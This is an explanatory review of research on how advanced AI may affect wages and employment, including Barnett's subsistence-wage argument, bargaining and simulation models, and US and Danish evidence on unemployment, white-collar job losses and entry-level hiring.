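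Thompson and colleagues also used the example of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16 percent, while people averaged 62 percent. They thought that beating people at such tasks could take many orders of magnitude more compute. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

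The sudden case seems to fit desk work better. AI of a given ability gets cheaper so quickly that once a model can do a job, it will probably soon do it for much less than a salary. Manual work looks more like the gradual case, because automating it also requires building robots.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) estimates about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125.

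His long-run argument is about resources that nobody can make more of. Write output as

Y = T × L^*a* × K^*b* × W^*c*

where T is technology, L is labour (including AGI workers), K is capital, W is land and other fixed resources, and *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *m* while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of *m*^(−*c*). With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages.

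Better technology can more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years, since AGI would also speed up research. But he argues that technology must eventually reach physical limits. Even 1 percent annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years. Once progress stops, there would be no further gains to offset the scarcity of land.

If all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below subsistence, because some workers would starve and the survivors would become scarce enough to earn more. AGI workers need only energy and hardware, so their numbers could keep growing even at a wage too low to feed a person.

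The formula supports the forecast for 2045 less strongly. Trammell notes that natural resources receive only a small share of income, which suggests that *c* is low. If *c* is 0.05, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages by 29 percent, which modest technical progress would offset. Land's share could rise as land became scarcer, so the effect might grow, but probably not within twenty years.

Barnett's short-run argument is stronger. AGI workers could multiply much faster than the factories, railways and power lines that make them productive. If *a* is 0.6 and the number of workers grows a hundredfold before anyone adds capital, wages fall by 84 percent. AGI would presumably help to build that capital, so it is uncertain how far wages would fall and for how long.

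Many people reach Barnett's conclusion by a shorter argument, asking why anyone would hire them if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell thinks this overlooks the price of electricity, since power companies can charge a lot for a kilowatt-hour if it powers a day's valuable work. The arrival of robots is then like an increase in population, which doesn't lower wages as long as capital and natural resources keep pace.

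The decline in the use of horses illustrates the worry. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but when cars arrived, the land and human effort used to keep horses became more valuable elsewhere. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before, and that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

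Smith raises the same example and concedes that it is a strong objection. Comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without also limiting them. Compute is such a limit, but energy isn't, because people need it too. Smith hopes chips will stay scarce for reasons specific to chipmaking, such as the cost of a chip factory, which has tended to double every four years. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that he was in effect arguing for some legal limit on how much land and energy data centres can use, so his optimism about wages depends partly on policy.

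Unlike horses, people also own property and vote, so very low wages need not mean poverty. Barnett and colleagues compare the future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They expect governments to share the wealth from AI because rich countries already redistribute a great deal, even though many rich people oppose it. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AGI firms could gain overwhelming political power. Past redistribution is limited evidence against this, because it took place in economies that needed most people's work.

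### When low pay becomes joblessness

Everyone in Restrepo's model has work, however little it pays. In reality, people can turn down low-paid jobs, and the law can forbid employers from offering them. If AI cuts the value of someone's work from $20 an hour to $10, whether they keep working depends on their circumstances.

| Her circumstances | What she does | How official statistics count her |
|---|---|---|
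| She has no other income, and the law allows a $10 wage | Takes the job | Employed |
| The minimum wage is $15 | Keeps applying, but nobody can legally hire her at $10 | Unemployed |
| Her benefits would stop if she took a job, so her reservation wage is $12 | Turns down $10 and keeps looking | Unemployed |
| She can live on dividends or a state payment | Stops looking | Outside the labour force |
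| She could earn $20 in another trade after a year of training | Trains and doesn't apply for jobs | Outside the labour force |

The same fall in the value of work can therefore produce low pay, high unemployment or a shrinking labour force. Generous support for people without jobs would make the collapse in pay much less painful, and would also make people more likely to stop working. If Barnett and colleagues are right about how rich everyone will be, most people might leave the labour force without the unemployment rate ever reaching 10 percent.

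Falling pay also slows job losses. If AI costs $8 an hour, replacing a worker who earns $20 saves $12, but replacing one whose pay has dropped to $12 saves only $4. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) builds this effect into its model and cites research by Blanchflower and Oswald, which found that in more than a dozen countries, wages were lower where unemployment was higher. But pay cuts would remove the incentive to automate entirely only if wages fell to the cost of AI. They can't fall that far if the minimum wage, or the lowest pay workers will accept, is above that cost.

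Economists have only recently begun to model unemployment from advanced AI directly. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes the simplest approach. If AI displaces a tenth of the work of 100 people, all of them could take a 10 percent pay cut, or 90 could keep their full pay while 10 lose their jobs. Output and total wages are the same either way. The split between lower pay and lost jobs is an assumption in the simulation, so the results can't show which is more realistic. The simulated unemployment rate also depends on how fast new tasks appear.

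*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2025) explains the split by modelling how firms and workers bargain. In the model, AI learns from the people who use it, and a firm occasionally gets the chance to replace a worker with it. The firm first tries to negotiate a lower wage. Suppose that staying together is worth $300,000 to the firm and the worker combined, beyond what she would have if unemployed. If AI alone is worth $200,000 to the firm, there is a lower wage that suits both sides. If it is worth $400,000, she would refuse any wage low enough for the firm. Higher unemployment benefits make the negotiation more likely to fail, because they reduce what the worker gains from keeping the job.

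When Wang and Wong fitted the model to US data, employment fell by 23 percent in the long run, with about half of the loss in the first five years. Everyone without a job in the model is looking for one, so this implies unemployment of more than 20 percent. The exact figure deserves little weight, because long-run employment in this outcome depends on just two numbers, how fast AI learns from each worker and how fast its abilities decay. In the model, AI stops improving once too few people are left to learn from, which wouldn't be true of an AGI that could learn by itself. With other plausible settings, the model also has an outcome in which AI improves without limit, firms keep their workers and employment rises slightly.

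### Losing jobs faster than people can move

Even workers who would accept lower pay can be out of work for a long time if their whole occupation shrinks. Changing occupations is harder when AI affects similar jobs at the same time. A copywriter might normally move into editing or public relations, but AI can do much of that work too. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) finds that automation and AI cluster in occupations that need similar skills. Because workers have few good alternatives, Fan's model predicts small shifts in employment between occupations and large pay gaps that persist in the long run.

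Cheap AI may raise unemployment less than expensive AI. In a simulated job market, *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) finds that AI workers raise unemployment by 4.1 percentage points if they cost 70 percent of a human wage, but by 9.2 points if they cost as much as people. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. AI applicants get jobs without having to search, so people compete for the remaining openings. The number of openings depends on how much customers buy, and cheaper AI presumably lowers prices, which increases sales and creates more jobs.

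Korinek and Jones's earlier models had no unemployment, but Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which they helped write, includes it. Its model divides workers into cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of US workers, and all others. AI reduces the demand for cognitive work, so pay there would have to fall to keep everyone employed. In the model, pay moves only half of the way to that level each year, and firms lay off workers in the meantime. Those workers then have trouble changing fields. Of the unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations who found a job in 2010–19, only 19 percent found one outside those occupations. In the paper's two harsher scenarios, switching becomes even harder.

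| Scenario for 2030 | GDP, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI | Labour share | Unemployment, all workers | Unemployment, cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 60.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.7% | 59.4% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | +2.1% | 56.1% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | +32.4% | +9.7% | 45.2% | 11.9% | 17.9% |

The substantial scenario is close to what this view predicts. Unemployment stays below 5 percent and the average wage rises a little, but output rises about four times as much, so the unemployment rate would not reflect most of the change. In the extreme scenario, pay falls behind and unemployment also passes 10 percent. Korinek, Jones and their colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios end in 2030, too early to show whether unemployment would stay high, and leave out any rapid progress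 in robotics.

The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that pay closes half of the gap each year. If pay adjusted more slowly, the model would produce more unemployment and smaller pay cuts. Economists don't agree on the right speed. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing employees, but the pay they offer new recruits moves almost one for one with productivity.

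## Whether AI has reduced employment overall since GPT-4

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in the year to November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 to 6.9 million. But Carbonaro reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000.

The two figures come from different surveys, one of households and one of employers' payrolls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) counts a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only if it is at least about 122,000, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change. Hiring has still been weak. The Bureau also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

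Unemployment can fall even when hiring is weak if few new workers are arriving. The US workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) reports that employers added an average of only 58,000 jobs a month over the latest six months, yet unemployment fell by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Is the labour force shrinking?

A falling unemployment rate is much less reassuring if people have stopped looking for work. That seems to have happened, because the published figure for the labour force is about a million lower than a year earlier.

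Berger argues that the fall is probably not real. Every January the Bureau adjusts its household survey to the Census Bureau's latest population estimate, but it doesn't revise the earlier months. A comparison of November 2025 with November 2026 therefore mixes two population estimates. In the Bureau's experimental series, which corrects for this, the labour force grew by 337,000.

The change in employment depends on which labour force series is used. The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million, so employment fell by about 100,000 if the labour force shrank by a million, but rose by roughly 1.2 million if it grew by 337,000. Berger's explanation is more convincing, because the participation rate (61.9 percent in October) and the employment-population ratio (59.3 percent) have hardly changed since January, when the Bureau last adjusted the figures. But labour force growth has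 slowed from more than a million the year before, and new population estimates, due within weeks, could still turn it into a decline.

Few people aged 25 to 54 are students or pensioners, so their employment rate is a useful check. It was 80.7 percent in November, not far below the record of 81.9 percent set in April 2000. In October another 6.0 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise that month's unemployment rate from 4.1 to 7.4 percent, still below the 10 percent mark for mass unemployment.

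In November, half of the unemployed had been looking for work for more than 12.2 weeks, the longest median in five years. Berger explains that the median rose because the number of people out of work for 14 weeks or less has fallen, while the number out of work for longer has stayed the same. So the typical search has not necessarily become harder, but people who were already struggling to find work have not benefited from the recovery.

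The United States doesn't have mass unemployment, and mainstream forecasters don't expect it soon. The three unemployment forecasts for 2027 that Carbonaro cites range from 4.1 to 4.5 percent. But national totals don't show what unemployment would have been without AI. If retirements and low immigration have made workers scarce, AI could have removed jobs without a visible rise in unemployment. Researchers therefore compare occupations, workers or firms that AI should affect a lot with others that it should affect less.

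### Has the mix of jobs changed?

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. A simple measure is the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers while nurses rise from 5 to 7 percent, that share is 2 percent. If AI were destroying jobs on a large scale in some occupations and not in others, the share should rise unusually fast.

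The Lab's first report covered the 33 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, by the same researchers, says the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than in the early years of office computers and of the internet. But the faster change began before ChatGPT came out. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

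Brookings' later review, *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, found that the change had still not sped up, and that occupations had shifted more sharply in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s. In May 2026 the Lab published a newer report, covering the period up to the first quarter of 2026. It again found no clear decline in employment in exposed occupations relative to a weighted blend of other occupations. Meng and Chen (2026) discuss this report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

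The Lab's researchers acknowledge that their broad approach could miss "a small fire starting on the stove". It could also miss larger job losses if they were spread evenly across occupations. If AI removed 3 percent of jobs in every occupation, the mix of occupations would not change.

### Are exposed workers losing their jobs?

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, studied unemployment directly in a March 2026 report. They first built a measure of what people actually use AI for, called observed exposure. They started with the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had judged AI could speed up, and kept those that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. A task counts in full if people hand it entirely to the AI, and half if they work on it with the AI. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

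Actual use of AI was far below what was possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at 75 percent. Occupations that employ 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

Massenkoff and McCrory then compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those who scored zero. The gap has widened very slightly since ChatGPT's release, but they could not distinguish the change from zero. They estimate that they would have detected a change of about one percentage point. If a white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession had doubled unemployment among the most exposed quarter from 3 to 6 percent, it would have been easy to see.

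A rise too small for them to detect could still affect many people, since one percentage point of a quarter of the labour force is about 400,000 workers. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data up to January 2026 and got a more precise estimate. The gap had widened by 0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The top of that range would mean about 250,000 more unemployed people.

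Anthropic has a stake in the answer, but the employment data are public and others have found similar results. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, at the Economic Innovation Group, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. A larger weakness is that observed exposure counts only Claude use, so it may understate exposure in occupations where workers prefer other AI models.

The unemployment rate by occupation also leaves out people who never got a first job, because the survey has no previous occupation to record for them. The evidence on young people is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that new graduates from the most AI-exposed degrees are at first 5 percentage points less likely to have a job. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in recent graduates'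 unemployment in summer 2026.

### Are exposed workers finding new jobs?

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs if it takes people longer to find work. In a simple model, the rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

where *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. If *s* is 1 percent and *f* is 24 percent, unemployment settles at 4.0 percent. If *f* then falls to 22.8 percent, unemployment rises to 4.2 percent, although nobody is more likely to lose a job.

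Ahn and Carollo (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, found something similar in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*. They sorted workers in the household survey by how exposed their occupations were to AI and by how often job advertisements in their field asked for AI skills. Workers who ranked high on both still had lower unemployment than others, as educated workers usually do, but their unemployment had risen more since language models arrived. They had become no more likely than others to lose their jobs, but their chances of finding a job or changing employers had fallen further. From 2023 onwards, their fields also had fewer vacancies per job-seeker than before the pandemic, while the market for less exposed workers had largely recovered.

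Ahn and Carollo estimate that all this has raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains when the economy is neither overheating nor in recession, by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly 340,000 people. They call this estimate considerably uncertain. A separate calculation, based on how unevenly the chances of finding work are now spread, gives 0.1 to 0.15 points.

This is some of the best evidence that AI has already affected employment, though the effect is small. It is compatible with the fall in actual unemployment during 2026, because the natural rate can rise while a recovering economy pulls the actual rate down. But the change is hard to attribute to AI, because interest rates rose steeply from 2022 and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Ahn and Carollo adjusted for conditions in each industry and for the overall economy, but a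 programmer may still have had more trouble than a nurse for reasons other than AI. They also found recent signs that hiring was recovering among the most exposed workers, which is hard to explain if AI was the main cause of the weakness, since AI was improving quickly at the time.

The later Brookings review describes research by Iscenko and Millet that supports the same conclusion. They found that job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The review also warns that exposure scores rank occupations differently. Many clerical jobs, for instance, rank high on measures of what AI could do but low on measures of how much people use it. The choice of score may help explain conflicting findings on unemployment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whom Ahn and Carollo cite, found some evidence that unemployment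 had risen more in exposed occupations, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag found the opposite.

### What happened in Danish workplaces

All these US studies infer workers' use of AI from their occupations. In Denmark, researchers can ask workers whether they use it and then look up their pay and hours in official records. Danes use chatbots about as much as Americans, and Danish firms can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones, so Danish results may apply to the United States too.

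For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces. They compared workers who had used chatbots for work with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

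It is essential to compare the change in each group, because people who use chatbots tend to earn more anyway. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the paper, found that chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users if their employers encouraged chatbot use, and 4 percent more if they didn't. Both groups of users had been just as far ahead before ChatGPT existed.

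By June 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to users' earnings or recorded hours. The 2025 paper's confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1 percent in either direction. For individual occupations, they generally excluded only changes larger than 6 percent, so a 5 percent fall in customer support workers' earnings could have gone undetected.

Users said that chatbots saved them 2.8 percent of their working hours on average, but the researchers found no sign that users went home earlier or that employers cut their hours to match. Firms where many people used chatbots also had not cut staff or total pay compared with firms where few did.

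The 2026 version extends the data to December 2024 and reaches the same conclusion, although it can rule out only average effects larger than 2 percent. It also compares workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and finds no difference in hiring, departures or total employment. The 11 occupations together accounted for a steady 20 percent of all hours worked in Denmark.

The comparison of individual workers could not include anyone whom AI had already pushed out, because everyone in the latest survey still had a job in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. The comparison of workplaces makes up for this, because it also follows people who have left.

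AI may also have affected users and non-users alike. If firms that had not yet adopted chatbots stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people, they would look no different from firms that had adopted them. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect was small, because the exposed occupations as a whole kept pace with the rest of the economy and almost no non-users thought AI had affected their pay.

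The Danish data stop in December 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work on their own. The results are good evidence that two years of chatbots had little effect on employment in Denmark, but they don't cover the AI that firms were using in 2026.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and its partner RAISE US published a much larger estimate, which Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States, they calculate, has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to hires that firms never made, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

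The 1.5 million is the difference between the actual number of jobs and the number there would be if the old trend had continued, so it depends on the growth rate assumed for white-collar employment. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020.

| Assumed growth per year | Jobs expected by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 44.2 million |
| 1.0% | 42.8 million |
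| 0.5% | 41.4 million |

Lowering the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point removes about 1.4 million expected jobs, which is nearly the whole gap.

The US labour force grew by roughly 1 percent a year in the late 2010s. Since February 2020 it has grown by a little under 0.6 percent a year, from about 164.5 million to 170.7 million. Slower labour force growth means slower job growth, with or without AI, so the pre-pandemic trend in job growth is probably too high a standard for judging AI's effect on employment.

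Slow workforce growth can't explain everything, however, because white-collar employment fell while other employment rose. The fall of 700,000 is the stronger of the two figures because it doesn't depend on any trend, but it does depend on the starting date. Many firms had only just finished a hiring boom by April 2023, so some of the decline may be a return to normal.

The timing also makes AI an unlikely main cause of the early losses. In April 2023 ChatGPT had been out for five months and GPT-4 for a few weeks. Ten months later only 5.4 percent of US firms reported using AI, according to Bonney and colleagues, cited by Humlum and Vestergaard. Many workers were using chatbots on their own initiative by then, but probably not enough to replace hundreds of thousands of their colleagues.

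If AI were the main cause, the losses should have sped up as AI improved. Recent figures are mixed for industries that employ many white-collar workers. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting but also cleaning and security, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. The information industry, which includes software publishing and the media, lost about 33,000 between August and October 2026. AI may account for part of the shortfall, particularly in the past year, but we can't tell how much from the estimate of 1.5 million.

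These figures can be consistent with the Budget Lab's finding that the mix of jobs has been steady. If 40 million of the country's 156 million payroll jobs were white-collar in April 2023, losing 700,000 of them while other jobs grew by 4.4 million would reduce their share from about 26 to 25 percent. A one-point change over three and a half years could easily look like stability on a chart.

### How much job loss the null results leave room for

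A study may find no effect because there was none, or because it was too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen, at New York University, tried to work out how much job loss the US studies can rule out. They found that two of the main survey comparisons can rule out surprisingly little.

Their calculation starts from how little people use AI at work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours, according to surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Respondents reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their total working hours. On average, an hour of using AI saved about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes.

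Meng and Chen then consider an extreme case in which employers use all the time AI saves to cut jobs, and none of it to do more or better work. If AI saves a team of 100 people 2 percent of their time, the employer keeps 98 of them. If the data can't rule out job losses this large, they can't rule out smaller ones either.

To test it, they need to know how much more people use AI in exposed occupations than in others. No survey measures this well for individual occupations, so they assume that hours of use are proportional to Anthropic's observed exposure. They repeat two comparisons using the household survey's data. One uses the Budget Lab's groups of occupations, and the other follows the economist Bharat Chandar in comparing the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed.

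For the Budget Lab's groups, the calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. People in the exposed occupations spend a little under 13 percentage points more of their working time using AI.
2. Each hour of use saves 0.36 hours, so they save about 4.6 percent more of their time.
3. If employers turned all of that into lost employment, employment in the exposed occupations would fall by about 4.6 percent relative to the others.
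4. The survey shows a relative rise of 1.3 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.0 percent to a rise of 7.6 percent.

A fall of 4.6 percent is within that interval, so the comparison can't rule it out. The table shows both comparisons, and the figures in its third row are back-calculated from Meng and Chen's results.

| | Budget Lab's groups | Chandar's groups |
|---|---|---|
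| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Change in relative employment (95% interval) | +1.3% (−5.0% to +7.6%) | +0.6% (−4.9% to +6.3%) |
| Change if every saved hour became lost employment | −4.6% | −3.8% |
| Hours saved per hour of AI use | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Largest loss the data allow, in hours of employment per hour of AI use | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The last two rows give the same comparison per hour of AI use. In the Budget Lab's groups, an hour of AI use saves about 22 minutes of work, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 23 minutes of employment.

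None of this is evidence that AI has destroyed jobs. In both comparisons, the best estimate is that employment grew slightly faster in the exposed occupations, and the intervals are as consistent with large gains as with large losses. The Budget Lab interval only barely includes the extreme case.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that much depends on their assumptions. They assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, and that nothing else made exposed and unexposed occupations grow at different rates. They also made several choices after seeing the results, including which occupations to leave out. In an earlier run, one version of the Budget Lab comparison did exclude the extreme case, but that result disappeared when they increased the number of random simulations behind the interval from 499 to nearly two million.

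The assumption about hours matters most. The extreme case could be excluded only if AI use rose about 10 percent more steeply with exposure than Meng and Chen assume. A rough check across 22 broad groups of occupations suggests that it rises much less steeply, which would make the null results even weaker. They warn that a pattern across such broad groups may not hold for individual occupations.

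Meng and Chen also used a larger source, the government's annual count of jobs by occupation. Between May 2022 and May 2025, occupations with more AI use grew slightly more slowly than similar occupations with less, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent before they could use the count to rule out the extreme case. When they also compared occupations across broad fields, the link between AI use and slow growth became much stronger. But a similar, less certain pattern had appeared between 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, so the stronger link may have little to do with AI.

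The Danish results are more informative, because Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workplaces had encouraged chatbots. Meng and Chen calculate that the largest job loss compatible with those results equals about a third of the working time that chatbots saved. Their calculation assumes that only young workers lost jobs, and that people who use chatbots because their employer encourages them save as much time as the average user. So up to the end of 2024, Danish firms probably did not turn most of the saved time into job cuts.

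In the United States, the low level of AI use also limits how large any hidden job losses could be. Even 2.2 percent of all working hours equals only about 3.6 million jobs, while 10 percent unemployment would require about 10 million more unemployed people than there are now.

That limit applies only to AI that people use in their own work. A survey of workers would not include the time saved by a customer service system that answers calls by itself, because no worker uses it, even if the employer needs far fewer workers as a result.

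## Whether AI is closing entry-level jobs

An employer can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. This hurts beginners most, because they have no job to keep. Figures on unemployment by occupation miss many of them, so several research teams have studied young or junior workers directly. Most find that fewer of these workers now have jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but the teams disagree about why.

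### What the payroll records show

The best-known evidence is from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many US employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The paper divides occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

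Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

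The 19 percent is the gap between young employment in exposed occupations and in other occupations, not the share of young people who lost work. In 2022, exposed occupations employed 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample, and the other occupations employed 43. An 11 percent fall in the first group removes about six workers, and a 10 percent rise in the second adds about four, so young employment as a whole fell by only about 2 percent. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a bookkeeper counts twice in the gap, as a loss in exposed occupations and a gain in the others. Employment in every older age group grew, so young workers still fell behind.

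The gap came from hiring, which after 2022 fell further for young workers in exposed occupations than for other young workers. Both groups left or lost their jobs less often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI in them, using Anthropic's distinction between handing a task to Claude and working on it with Claude's help. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher in this kind of use had about 10 percent less growth in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds, 4 percent less for those aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference for older workers. There is no such decline among young workers where people mostly use AI as an assistant, and employment of workers over 40 has grown slightly faster in those occupations.

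This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it. But people may hand tasks over to AI mainly in occupations where the work is routine, and employers could have been cutting junior jobs there for other reasons.

Pay has hardly reacted. Base salaries and young recruits' starting salaries followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers may also be slow to change pay scales.

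### How firm the 19 percent is

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether those other differences could explain the gap. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
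| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. If AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' learning, or the market for graduates weakened for another reason unrelated to AI, the smaller figure is more accurate.

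Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell back to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If firms had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped about there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, where over-hiring was most notorious.

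The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. The survey's figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment of young workers growing much faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The decline in white-collar business services therefore looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

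### Whether the decline began too early

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, argue that the timing rules out AI as the main cause. Advertisements for exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022 and then began the fall that Brookings also noted. This was over six months before ChatGPT was released, and just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest-rate rises in forty years. By the time OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security guarantees for companies, in August 2023, much of the early fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened.

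They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, everyone would get a year older if nobody joined or left for a year. The 22-to-25 group would shrink by a quarter because no new 22-year-olds would arrive, while older groups would lose some people to age but gain others from the group below. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, which supports this explanation. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Google.

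The same arithmetic makes the recent widening of the gap less alarming. The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, count this as a reason to suspect AI, since interest rates had peaked long before. But the gap would also have widened if everyone joined an occupation at 22 and employers had cut their hiring of beginners by 21 percent in November 2022, then held it at that level. Each year, one more of the four age groups from 22 to 25 would have been 21 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. The gap would have reached 14 percent by July 2025 and 19 percent by June 2026, close to the actual figures, without any further fall in hiring after 2022.

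Real careers vary more than this example, but the widening gap suggests that hiring of beginners in exposed occupations has probably stayed low, which counts against a purely temporary cause. Hiring has not necessarily kept falling as AI improved. In the example, the gap would stop growing in late 2026, so a much larger gap in 2027 would suggest that hiring had fallen again.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reach a similar conclusion about timing from other data. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad groups of occupations. In the groups exposed to AI, the risk began to rise in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once they allowed for the possibility that exposed occupations might react differently to interest rates, the period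 after ChatGPT explained almost nothing more.

That last result is less decisive than it seems, because interest rates rose steeply just as chatbots began to spread, and the effects of the two are easy to confuse in a statistical model. Insurance claims also leave out most people looking for a first job, so Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study them. The graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier graduates had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a poor market for graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

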